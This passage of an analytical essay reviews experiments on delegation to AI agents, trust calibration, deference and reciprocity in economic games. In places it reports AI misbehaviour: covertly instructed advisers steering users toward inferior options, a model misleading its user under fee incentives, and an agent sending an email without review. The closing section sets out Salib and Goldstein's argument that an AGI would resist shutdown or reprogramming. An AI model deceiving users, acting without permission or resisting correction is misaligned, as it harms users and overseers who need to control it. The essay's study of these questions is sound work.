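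On average, participants rewarded even failures. In the group that could use the algorithm, they gave 8.5 units to someone whose own work failed and 13.0 to someone whose algorithm failed. This difference, worth about 44 cents, is statistically significant (p = 0.041). In the group with human delegates, the amounts were 7.3 and 8.3, which did not differ significantly. When the outcome was good, delegating did not significantly affect the reward in either group.

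This is suggestive evidence that people are more lenient toward someone whose machine has failed. But finding a significant gap in one group and an insignificant gap in the other does not establish that the two gaps differ, and Feier and colleagues report no direct test of the difference.

Participants did not take much advantage of this leniency either. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best predictor of delegating was how many mistakes people thought they had made themselves. Of these three sets of experiments, only Hüholt and Szech's shows people delegating more often to a machine than to a person.

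People may be lenient about failures but still resent the delegation itself. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) used a modified trust game in which borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision, and even less likely when the delegate was an algorithm. They attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. Lenders were nevertheless more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person.

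### Liability as a reason to keep control

Someone who is legally responsible for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to keep control, so it would be wrong to explain their refusal to delegate as a love of authority. Suppose a bad payment leaves the owner with −$90 and also brings a $50 penalty. The penalty raises the threshold from 0.952 to 0.968, so the owner should accept at most one bad payment in 31 instead of one in 21. This increase comes from making the bad outcome worse and does not involve k.

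Bartling and colleagues' design best rules out fear of further penalties as the reason bosses wanted to keep the decision, because the gambles they compared already included everything a boss could earn or lose. In the blame experiments, Hüholt and Szech's participants faced no punishment and had no money of their own at stake, which leaves only a private sense of responsibility as a motive. Feier and colleagues allowed punishment, so their experiment measures a form of liability instead of ruling it out.

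Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's comparison between delegates would not settle the matter in a real firm. A manager equally liable for mistakes by software and by staff would be reluctant to delegate to either, as their participants were.

Insurance could help separate the motives outside the laboratory. An owner fully insured against bad payments and penalties always ends with at least $10. If they believe the agent is right 99% of the time and still refuse to delegate, liability can't be the reason. Unless they would feel enormously betrayed by a mistake, they must value control at nearly $5 or more.

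### Effects on the threshold

With $90 at stake, an owner who values control at $2 should accept at most one bad payment in 35, while an owner who would pay $2 to avoid the decision should accept one in 15. Judged by money alone, the owner who values control trusts the agent too little. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since people are entitled to enjoy running their own affairs. But a developer who mistakes a refusal to delegate for distrust will offer more evidence of accuracy, which may raise the owner's estimate of p without changing k.

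Blame-shifting leads to too much trust, and someone else often bears the loss. Suppose an employee pays the firm's invoices, and delegating a payment to an AI agent saves them time worth $5 when the payment is right. A bad payment costs the firm $100, but the employee only gets a reprimand, which feels as bad as losing $20, or $10 if the boss is more forgiving of machine errors.

| Loss that counts | Size of loss | Threshold probability |
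| --- | --- | --- |
| The employee's usual reprimand | $20 | 0.80 |
| The employee's milder reprimand | $10 | 0.67 |
| The firm's money | $100 | 0.95 |

If the agent gets 75% of payments right, the employee will delegate only when they expect the milder reprimand. The firm then loses $25 per payment on average and saves less than $5 of the employee's time.

As in Huang and colleagues' model, the employee has less reason to check than the firm would like. With the earlier 25-cent check that catches three-quarters of bad payments, an employee facing the milder reprimand would stop checking once the agent was right 96.7% of the time, while the firm would want checking to continue until the agent reached 99.7%. Hüholt and Szech raise a similar doubt about keeping a "human in the loop", because people who want to avoid responsibility may not look critically at the AI's work. If they also talk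 themselves into a higher opinion of the AI, as the donation experiment suggests, they will stop checking even sooner.

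## Experiments on how well trust tracks an AI system's reliability

Betrayal, control and blame affect how reliable an agent has to be before people will let it act. Whether people delegate the right tasks also depends on how well they judge the agent's reliability at each one. Calibration is how closely people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness on each task.

### Measuring calibration

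If a researcher knows how often an agent succeeds at each of several tasks, a well-calibrated person with a threshold of 90% would delegate every task at which the agent succeeds at least that often, and no others. Real choices are noisier, so researchers look at how steeply delegation rises with the success rate and whether the rise comes near the threshold. Someone with this threshold who starts delegating at 80% trusts the agent too much, and someone who waits until 98% trusts it too little. Someone whose delegation hardly changes with the success rate trusts the agent too much on some tasks and too little on others.

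Averages can hide that last pattern. In the table, a bad payment again leaves the owner with −$35, which puts the threshold at 0.90.

| Task | Agent's success rate | Owner's estimate | Right choice | Owner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat bills from known suppliers | 98% | 88% | Delegate | Do by hand |
| Invoices in foreign currencies | 91% | 91% | Delegate | Delegate |
| First payments to new suppliers | 81% | 91% | Do by hand | Delegate |
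| All three | 90% | 90% | Delegate two | Delegate two |

If the three kinds of payment are equally common, the owner earns $8.67 per payment, less than the $10 they would earn by doing everything by hand or the $11.50 they would earn by making the right choices. A survey of how much they trust the agent would not reveal the problem, because their average estimate is exactly right and so is the number of tasks they delegate.

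Choices alone don't reveal the cause of a mistake either, so an experiment has to measure the owner's estimate separately from their threshold.

### How well people judge each other

People's trust in other people is not especially well calibrated. In *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, Evans and Krueger (2014) had 57 Brown University students play the first mover in 24 two-choice trust games, each with different payoffs and a randomly chosen partner. They varied risk and temptation independently. Risk was (S − L)/(G − L), the threshold probability for someone who cares only about money. Temptation was the share of their largest possible payoff that the second mover would give up by honouring trust. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, where the second mover could keep $22 or settle for $15, temptation would be 32%.

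For 33 of the students, the researchers covered each payoff with a box that opened only when the student moved the mouse over it. Students skipped at least one of the two payoffs that determine temptation in 31% of games. They skipped at least one of the three that determine risk in only 15%. First movers' decisions also depended mainly on risk, even though second movers were much less likely to honour trust when temptation was high. This was still true after the researchers allowed for how much each feature affected the average return to trusting.

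In a second experiment, 74 first movers recruited online also predicted how many second movers would honour trust in each game. They understood that temptation matters but underestimated how much. The share of second movers who honoured trust was about 39 percentage points lower at the highest level of temptation than at the lowest, but first movers predicted a drop of only 23 points. When deciding whether to trust, they gave these predictions less than half the weight they gave to risk. Evans and Krueger conclude that people trust too much when the other person is unlikely to reciprocate and too little when the other person is likely to.

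Participants trusted at close to the right rate overall, but often in the wrong cases, like the owner in the table. The students trusted in about a third of games, and trusting would have benefited them on average in a quarter of all games. Online participants trusted in 51% of games, and trusting would have benefited them in 58%.

An owner who reasoned this way would consider the size of a possible loss carefully but never ask whether the agent's developer earns a fee for each payment. Temptation is only one clue to what a second mover will do, though, and Evans and Krueger note that people may make more use of other clues. These include past behaviour, which is usually what an owner has to judge an agent by.

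### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Early research on trust in algorithms produced two apparently opposite findings. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

Irlenbusch thinks both happen in some circumstances, and that it is better to ask about "calibrated reliance", meaning whether people rely on AI when it improves their decisions and hold back when it doesn't. His survey of experiments includes failures in each direction. In one by Chevrier and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow bad advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, and earned less as a result. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler found that managers often failed to delegate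 hiring decisions to an algorithm that was better at making them.

Both results could arise partly because people respond only weakly to reliability, and there is some direct evidence that they do. Diecidue and colleagues, whose study is also in Irlenbusch's survey, found that people can fail to distinguish adequately between different chances that a machine's prediction is right. Li and colleagues found something similar when students bet on partners in a trust game.

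People may refuse to use an accurate system even when they have judged its reliability correctly. Irlenbusch points out that some people object on principle to having a machine make certain decisions. He also cites Allen and Choudhury, who found that experienced workers were more averse to an algorithm because they felt more accountable for accepting bad advice. This sense of accountability may raise their threshold for using the algorithm, just as liability does.

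### Learning about one system across several tasks

Bayes' rule gives how much an owner's belief should change after each payment. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's beliefs do change. They recruited 240 American adults online for three tasks in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

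At the start of a task, the researchers asked each participant what they would believe about the AI's reliability after one correct answer and after one wrong one. The less someone expected to change their mind, the firmer their initial opinion. The researchers used these predictions and Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person should adjust their belief after every later answer. Participants adjusted in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

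This can slow learning a great deal. Suppose an owner thinks an agent gets 70% of payments right, and holds that opinion as firmly as if they had seen ten payments. By Bayes' rule, 20 correct payments in a row should raise the estimate to 90%. If the owner adjusts the estimate only half as much after each payment, reaching 90% takes about 80 correct payments. The owner would be similarly slow to notice that an agent had got worse.

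Slow learning may still be compatible with algorithm aversion, in which a few visible errors are supposed to reduce trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify. The 50% figure combines reactions to right and wrong answers, so people could react more strongly to errors than to successes. But Tan and colleagues' repeated trust game, described earlier, suggests that they don't, since participants learned less from an AI's bad results than from a person's.

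Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Being 10 points more confident in the AI at the end of one task raised their starting estimate for the next by about 3 points. At that rate, if an agent's email drafts made its owner 20 points more confident in it, the owner's starting estimate for payments would rise by about 6 points. That could take the estimate from 86% to 92%, past a threshold of 90%, before the owner had seen the agent make a payment.

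Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in counting any carryover as an error. They reason that the three tasks were unrelated, so a rational user should start afresh on each. But participants did not know that a script determined the AI's accuracy, and outside the experiment a system that does badly at one task may well do badly at another. Some carryover is reasonable when tasks draw on common abilities. The experiment shows that early experience affects later beliefs, but not that a carryover of 3 points in 10 is too much with real agents.

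Some of the apparent carryover also comes from stable differences between people. The estimate was 3 points after adjusting for some participants being more optimistic throughout, and 4.3 points without that adjustment. Participants who generally trusted automation more started each task with higher expectations, by about 8 points for each step on a five-point scale. Those who knew more about AI also started with higher expectations.

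People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their own ability. They also delegated more on travel and pictures than on grammar, as they should have, since the AI was always worst at grammar. Because this never varied, the experiment can't show whether people were responding to the AI's accuracy or preferred to do grammar themselves.

People's experience with one system can also affect their trust in others. Biswas and colleagues report that Richardson and colleagues found people less willing to use unrelated algorithms after one had performed badly. Manoli and colleagues found that participants who saw one AI behave harmfully extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more than they did with people. This distrust may be unwarranted when the systems have nothing in common, but two products from different firms can run on the same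 underlying model, in which case a failure by one is good evidence about the other.

### Advice and action

Much of the research on reliance is about advice. Biswas and colleagues distinguish consulting an AI, where the user makes the final decision, from delegating to it, where the AI's answer is final. Their experiment is about delegation, but a wrong answer could harm only the participant's own bonus, and participants saw the correct answer straight away.

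When an agent pays invoices instead of advising on them, its owner can't check a payment that has already gone out and may not learn for months that the invoice was forged. Until then, they will count the payment as a success, which affects how well their trust matches the agent's reliability. Results on how people form beliefs about a system's accuracy probably carry over from advice to action, but results on how often people accept its output should carry over much less, because the threshold for letting a system act differs from the threshold for accepting its advice.

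*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) provides some evidence of that difference. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
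| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a risk. Even a student who had told the agent to send the email once it was written thought it should have stopped for a review. Most students considered the email itself adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret," meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

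High stakes alone did not have this effect. A student could lose marks by submitting the wrong version of an assignment, but the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting it. The researchers suggest that the email was different because nobody could take it back and another person would read it. They acknowledge that the two tasks differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered.

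Pochampally and colleagues suggest that opinions of an agent's competence may carry over between tasks while preferences about its autonomy depend on the task. This would reconcile the students' task-by-task judgements with the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found. In the earlier formula, p would carry over but the threshold wouldn't. Delegation regret also seems to correspond to k, the value of control, because the students minded losing the decision even when the result was good. If so, k would be larger for sending emails than for searching files.

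Pochampally and colleagues describe the students' trust as calibrated to each task, but they didn't measure how often the agent succeeded at each one, so the ratings can't show whether trust was at the right level. The students also thought the agent did worst on the email, which could explain part of the drop in trust. The students rated the agent after it had acted and didn't choose whether to let it act, so someone who regretted one email might still let the agent send more.

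### Work that looks right

A user can learn from an agent's record only if they can recognise its mistakes. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the screen showed the right answer after every round, but real users often have to judge for themselves whether the agent was right.

Two studies cited by Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to match their trust to an AI system's reliability. In the first, He and colleagues found that people easily misjudge an agent when its plans look plausible but contain subtle errors. In the second, Virk and Liu found that people who don't program often missed critical flaws in AI-written data analyses, even after a warning that the AI makes mistakes. A general warning doesn't help a user decide which part of an analysis to doubt.

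Expertise seems to help people work with an agent, but it also seems to slow them down. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science experience thought aloud while using the same agent on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they completed less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more, which could explain some of the invalid solutions.

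An AI system's mistakes are even harder to notice when its goal differs from the user's. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues, with 233 participants. Each participant rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and one of them also had a set of established persuasion techniques.

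The advisers with a hidden aim shifted preferences towards the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 98% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87% for the adviser with only a hidden aim and 79% for the one that also had persuasion techniques. Unlike Evans and Krueger's students, these participants could not look up the other side's incentives. Their ratings show that users' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an agent is acting in their interest.

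### Experts who adopted the agent's view

Experts also defer to agents on questions that have no right answer. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), professional analysts 86% of the time chose the option their agent favoured, although the researchers had picked that option at random.

In Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data and then recommended whether to expand or end a programme. The analysis involved four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know about this.

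If the agent had no influence, participants would have agreed with it half the time. Participants who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. The agent's lean towards one of the two final recommendations had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the four random leans alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

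Most participants didn't realize how much they had deferred to the agent, or at least didn't say so. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

The 86% figure measures deference rather than overtrust. Both options were defensible, so participants who followed the agent made no mistake and had little reason to argue. Relying on the agent for the work overall may even have been wise. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it.

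An accountant who signs off on an agent's judgements mostly repeats the agent's opinion, though the firm may think it has a second one. If many firms use the same model, they will also lean the same way. One reservation about the evidence is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started, according to the German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026). However, the agent's lean changed the chance of choosing a given option by 72 points, and an effect that large is unlikely to depend on the late registration.

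### Which remedies helped

Information about performance has helped more than explanations of how a system works. Dargnies and colleagues tried both in a hiring experiment, the most useful comparison in Irlenbusch's survey. Explaining how the algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. Showing managers their own errors made them delegate more, because they had been overestimating their ability to pick good applicants. An owner could make the same mistake by assuming that they never pay a forged invoice themselves. They would then overstate S, the payoff from keeping the job, and set the threshold too high.

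Explanations can also reduce trust without good reason. Schmidt and colleagues asked people to classify film reviews with an AI's help, and found that highlighting keywords or showing confidence scores could reduce trust when the AI's reasoning looked odd to a person, though such reasoning may still be accurate. Telling people that advice comes from an AI does little to prevent overtrust. Leib and colleagues found that people followed an AI's advice to be dishonest about equally often whether or not they knew its source.

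Filiz and colleagues found that experience and feedback reduced algorithm aversion in forecasting. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that feedback increased reliance on AI but seldom removed people's wish for personal control. Greiner and colleagues found that people relied more on an algorithm's advice when their pay depended on their results than when it was fixed.

More reliance on an AI system is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Jung and Seiter found that time pressure makes people less confident in their own forecasts and so more reliant on an algorithm, which would do harm if the algorithm were bad. An adequate test of a remedy for under-reliance would include tasks the AI does poorly and check that people delegate those tasks less.

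People can be slow to adjust their trust even when feedback is accurate. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after every round and could earn a bonus, but they adjusted their beliefs only half as far as they should have. Investors in a study by Germann and Merkle cared more about returns than about whether a person or an algorithm produced them, but they had trouble telling skill from luck and were slow to move to the better algorithm. An owner who judges an agent by a short record has the same trouble telling skill from luck.

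Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a separate record for each kind of task, along with the number of examples behind it. This would address carryover and slow learning, but they have not tested it. IT之家 reports that, for experts' judgement calls, the Anthropic researchers propose having the agent present the strongest case for each side or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because participants often gave up positions they had already taken.

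Another approach is to let the AI decide which tasks to hand back. Fügener and colleagues found that people and an AI together could outperform the AI alone when the AI chose what to delegate to the person. People did worse when they had to choose, because they couldn't tell which tasks were hard for them. Letting the agent choose spares the owner from judging each invoice, but it works only if the agent reports its doubts honestly, and the language model in the Confidence Game often did not.

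## Experiments on reciprocity between people and AI systems

Being trusted can make people behave better. In the trust game, the first mover takes a risk that benefits the second mover, and many second movers reciprocate. Reciprocity means giving something up to reward kind treatment or punish unkind treatment. It helps explain how trust survives among strangers, because people trust when they expect kindness in return.

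A bookkeeper who is given access to the firm's bank account may be more careful in return for that trust. With an AI agent, this exchange could fail because people may see no need to reciprocate with a machine, or because the machine may not respond to being trusted.

### People repaying machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had people play one-shot games with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that reproduced how people had behaved in the same game. In their trust game, both players got 30 points if the first mover declined to trust. If the first mover trusted, the second could give each player 70 points, or keep 100 and leave the first mover with nothing.

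First movers trusted the AI about as often as they trusted a person (78% of the time for the AI and 74% for a person). Second movers honoured a person's trust 75% of the time but the AI's only 34% of the time. Of the second movers, 83% predicted that the AI would trust them and 79% predicted that a person would, so they had not expected the AI to be less cooperative.

At these rates, a machine would do better not to trust people. Trusting earns more on average than the safe 30 points only if second movers honour trust at least 43% of the time. The average payoff from trusting is 52.5 points when they honour it 75% of the time and 24 points when they honour it 34% of the time.

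Participants also cooperated less with the AI than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma (36% compared with 49%). But Karpus and colleagues found no significant difference in the stag hunt, a game in which abandoning a cooperative partner lowers one's own payoff. People therefore seem to have exploited the AI for a higher payoff rather than out of a desire to beat a machine.

A first mover in the trust game may only be trying to earn more, so repaying them isn't necessarily repaying a kindness. The researchers therefore designed another game, in which the participant's partner could either secure a payoff immediately or let the participant make the final decision, even though doing so could not earn the partner anything extra. The participant then either split four stars evenly or took all four. Participants shared with 43% of the people who had taken this risk for them, but with only 22%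 of the AI agents. Those who exploited an AI also felt much less guilty than those who exploited a person.

Upadhyaya and Galizzi (2023), in *In bot we trust?*, repeated the trust game with 539 participants, all second movers. Participants honoured a person's trust 58% of the time and a bot's 42%, just below the 43% that a first mover needs. Those who scored higher on honesty and humility repaid more, whether their partner was a person or a bot. Having a better opinion of AI made no significant difference.

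### Who bears the loss

Keeping all the points may not be selfish if the machine has no use for them. Upadhyaya and Galizzi did not say whether their bot earned anything, so participants could reasonably have thought that nobody would lose. In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution. Second movers still exploited it, though they may have had little sympathy for an institution.

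A better test has the AI act for a particular person, as in the five-game ChatGPT experiment mentioned earlier, from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). The second mover could return between 0 and 6 units, which went to a real participant even if ChatGPT had made the first move on that participant's behalf. Second movers returned 2.55 units when the person had chosen to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. This 8% drop is statistically significant, but it looks much smaller than the differences in the other two studies. The designs also differ in other ways, so the drop may not be smaller entirely because the AI acted for a real person.

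Some people still exploit AI agents even when another person loses as a result. In *Exploiting the machine* (2025), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues had people play the prisoner's dilemma with an artificial agent that acted for a human. People cooperated with the agent as often as with a person in one-shot games, but less often in repeated games, where they were also more likely to defect while expecting their partner to cooperate.

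Results also vary by country and by study. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while participants in Japan treated the two alike and felt similarly about exploiting either. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) compared partners labelled human and AI. It found that mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the AI and that exploitation was fairly rare.

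This matters to owners because an agent will often have to trust other people. Suppose the firm's agent pays a new supplier a deposit before delivery. The supplier is now the second mover, and may feel less obliged to deliver than if the owner had dealt with them directly. If so, an owner who bases the agent's limits on their own experience with suppliers would set those limits too high. It might help if the agent told the supplier whose money it is spending.

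Hiding that an agent is a machine might also help. Dvorak and colleagues found that when people didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person had made a decision, they behaved as they did toward a person. But Karpus and colleagues warn that this could backfire, because people who suspect that any partner might be a machine could start exploiting humans too. They add that machines that learn from such encounters may come to predict less cooperation and cooperate less themselves.

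### The effect of conversation

In most of these games, participants could not talk to their partner. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), Anwar and Georgalos let people chat with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 234 participants. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Defecting on a cooperative partner gained a player 7 points immediately. If both players then defected for the rest of the game, that player lost 13 points in each later round, for an average total of 52.

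Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without conversation. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. With the same opportunities to chat, participants cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, but this difference was borderline significant and faded in later games.

The experiment shows that people don't always exploit a cooperative machine. Anwar and Georgalos did not have pairs of people play without chatting, so we can't tell whether chatting removed a tendency to exploit machines more than people. That tendency may not have existed in this game, since exploiting a partner is less attractive when the partner can retaliate.

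Participants also seem to have used different strategies with the AI than with a human. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner (40%), but nobody appeared to use it with the AI. The most common strategy with the AI was to cooperate regardless of what it did (40%, compared with 15% with a human). These estimates are less certain than the cooperation rates because the model rarely defected first, so most participants never had to respond to a defection.

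If they are right, people give up the protection that reciprocity offers, because someone who cooperates whatever happens will keep trusting an agent that has started to abuse that trust. Participants in Tan and colleagues' repeated trust game likewise kept investing in an AI that failed to repay them. Anwar and Georgalos also found that people almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

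### People trusting language models

People do not always trust a language model as readily as they trusted the AI in Karpus and colleagues' study. Participants in that study had read that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, 74% of first movers trusted a person and 62% trusted ChatGPT. The 2,905 participants in the main experiment also cooperated less with ChatGPT than with a person in the prisoner's dilemma (49% compared with 56%) and in the stag hunt (70% compared with 76%).

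Whether this caution was a mistake depends on the game. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, where a participant who also cooperated earned 8 units and one who played safe earned 5. The 30% who played safe underestimated ChatGPT and each earned 3 units less than they could have. ChatGPT also always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but a selfish participant who expected this would still defect, earning 8 units instead of 5. In the trust game, ChatGPT returned little as second mover, so first movers were right to be cautious.

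Participants got no feedback between games, so they could not learn any of this. They may have applied one general opinion of ChatGPT to every game, which would be a case of the poor calibration described earlier. Even so, when they could let ChatGPT decide for them, they did so in about 40% of cases, and in more than half when the decision was whether to trust. They delegated slightly more often when their partner would not find out.

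The model was an early version of ChatGPT, and the researchers had told it to pretend to be a person, so its choices are weak evidence about current agents. However, people's reluctance to trust a partner they know is an AI may persist with newer models.

### Making the model more humanlike

Developers might hope to overcome such reluctance by making a model friendlier. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each participant chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name and picture, wrote informally with emojis, varied its speed, and was warm and curious about the user. The least humanlike version had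 a robot picture and kept to the facts.

Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot. Each had 100 points, worth real money, and the researchers tripled whatever they sent to the chatbot. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that nobody knew how the AI made its decisions and that it was motivated to maximise its own points.

People rated the most humanlike version as more human, by about 0.4 on a five-point scale, and exchanged more messages with it. But the average number of points they sent was almost identical in the two versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference.

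Under Vanneste and Puranam's theory, the friendlier manner could have made the AI seem more able and also made participants expect a betrayal to hurt more, with the two effects cancelling out. A simpler explanation is that it did neither, since participants did not rate the humanlike version as more intelligent, competent or conscious.

The average may also hide differences between countries. Humanlike design increased self-reported trust in AI among Brazilian participants, and one version of it reduced self-reported trust among Japanese participants. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because each version had only about 100 participants per country. A chat about food is also a poor guide to what people would do after an agent had handled their invoices for a month.

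### How much models return

Language models have had a reputation for generosity in economic games. Anwar and Georgalos cite several studies, including one by Xie and colleagues (2024), in which models cooperated substantially more than people do. However, ChatGPT's behaviour in the five games shows that cooperating is different from repaying trust.

Yan and colleagues measured what 20 models expect second movers to return. Their method resembles a game of telephone:

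1. The researchers show the model five past trust games and ask it to predict what share of the money the next second mover will return.
2. They use this share to generate five new games, with some randomness.
3. They show the new games to a fresh copy of the model, and repeat the process 30 times.

Five games contain little information, so each chain gradually depends less on the starting data and more on the model's own expectations. The researchers ran 270 of these chains for each model, with starting shares between 10% and 90%.

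GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the distribution of human returns, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted returns below the human average of 37%. Some models' answers clustered around two values. Because the human average is close to the break-even point of one third, fairly small differences between models could determine whether trusting them is profitable.

But the prompt asked each model to imagine being an economist and predict what another player would do. A model can expect little from others and still be generous itself. GPT-5.2 predicted low returns here, but it cooperated on its first move in at least nine games out of ten when it played for itself in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. The two experiments also used different games, so this does not prove that its predictions and choices diverge, but it is a reason not to treat one as a measure of the other.

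Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 play the second mover. Its expectations predicted its choices well, with a correlation of 0.823. The human averages predicted them almost as well, at 0.817, so measuring the model's expectations added little to the accuracy of the predictions.

The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1 predicted that second movers would return 18% of the money to a first mover who was neither warm nor competent, and 45% to one who was both. A dollar sent would bring back 55 cents in the first case and $1.34 in the second. Nearly all the increase depended on warmth, since competence without warmth added less than 2 percentage points. If the model acted on these predictions, an agent's trustworthiness could depend on how its user came across.

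### Disposition or imitation

A model that returns points in a trust game may have a stable tendency to repay trust, or it may be continuing a kind of text it saw in training. Economics papers often describe the trust game and its results, so a model trained on them could produce a typical answer without any such tendency. The title of Johnson and Obradovich (2025), *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*, describes this problem well.

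Older models show signs of imitation. Dvorak and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT justified its choices in technical language, often citing expected payoffs, and suggest that it had learned about the games mainly from scientific writing. According to Anwar and Georgalos, Kasberger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 cooperated at about the same rate regardless of the rewards or how likely the game was to continue, whereas people respond to both. This finding is not conclusive evidence of imitation, because a player who was kind to everyone would also ignore the rewards.

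Researchers can make imitation harder by disguising the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma to models as a choice between investing in "project green" and "project blue", and first quizzes them on the rules. Researchers could similarly rewrite a trust game as a story about two firms and a shared refund, with payoffs that no published experiment has used. If a model repaid trust as well in the disguised version as in the standard one, recall of the literature would be a less likely explanation for its behavior.

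A second experiment could vary whether the first mover chose to risk their money or a computer sent it automatically. A model that reciprocates should return more when the first mover chose to take the risk, while a model that has only learned that second movers usually return about a third would return the same amount either way.

Neither experiment would address the problem that a model loses nothing by returning points, and it is unclear what would. Researchers could come closer by giving an agent a task and limited computing time, then checking whether it returns borrowed time that it needs to finish. In the Confidence Game, a prompt that described fees was enough to make a model mislead its user, which suggests that a model that is generous with worthless points may stop being generous when it has a conflicting goal.

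An agent that reliably imitated an honest bookkeeper would serve the firm's owner just as well as an honest one. But imitation depends on recognising the situation, and an agent that behaves honestly in a trust game might fail to do so when it meets a forged letterhead in a queue of 200 invoices, because the two situations look nothing alike.

### Offering AI systems rights and deals

So far the AI has had nothing of its own to gain from being trustworthy. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems such an incentive. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can pursue long-term plans. They expect these systems to have some goals that humans don't share.

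They argue that current law would put humans and these systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can leave the other alone or try to disempower it permanently. For example, a company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve its goals if it is switched off or reprogrammed. Its resistance then gives humans a stronger reason to act first, even though both sides would be better off leaving each other alone.

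Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects to be shut down. A promise not to shut it down would not be credible, since humans could break it later. It would also benefit the AI only at humans' expense.

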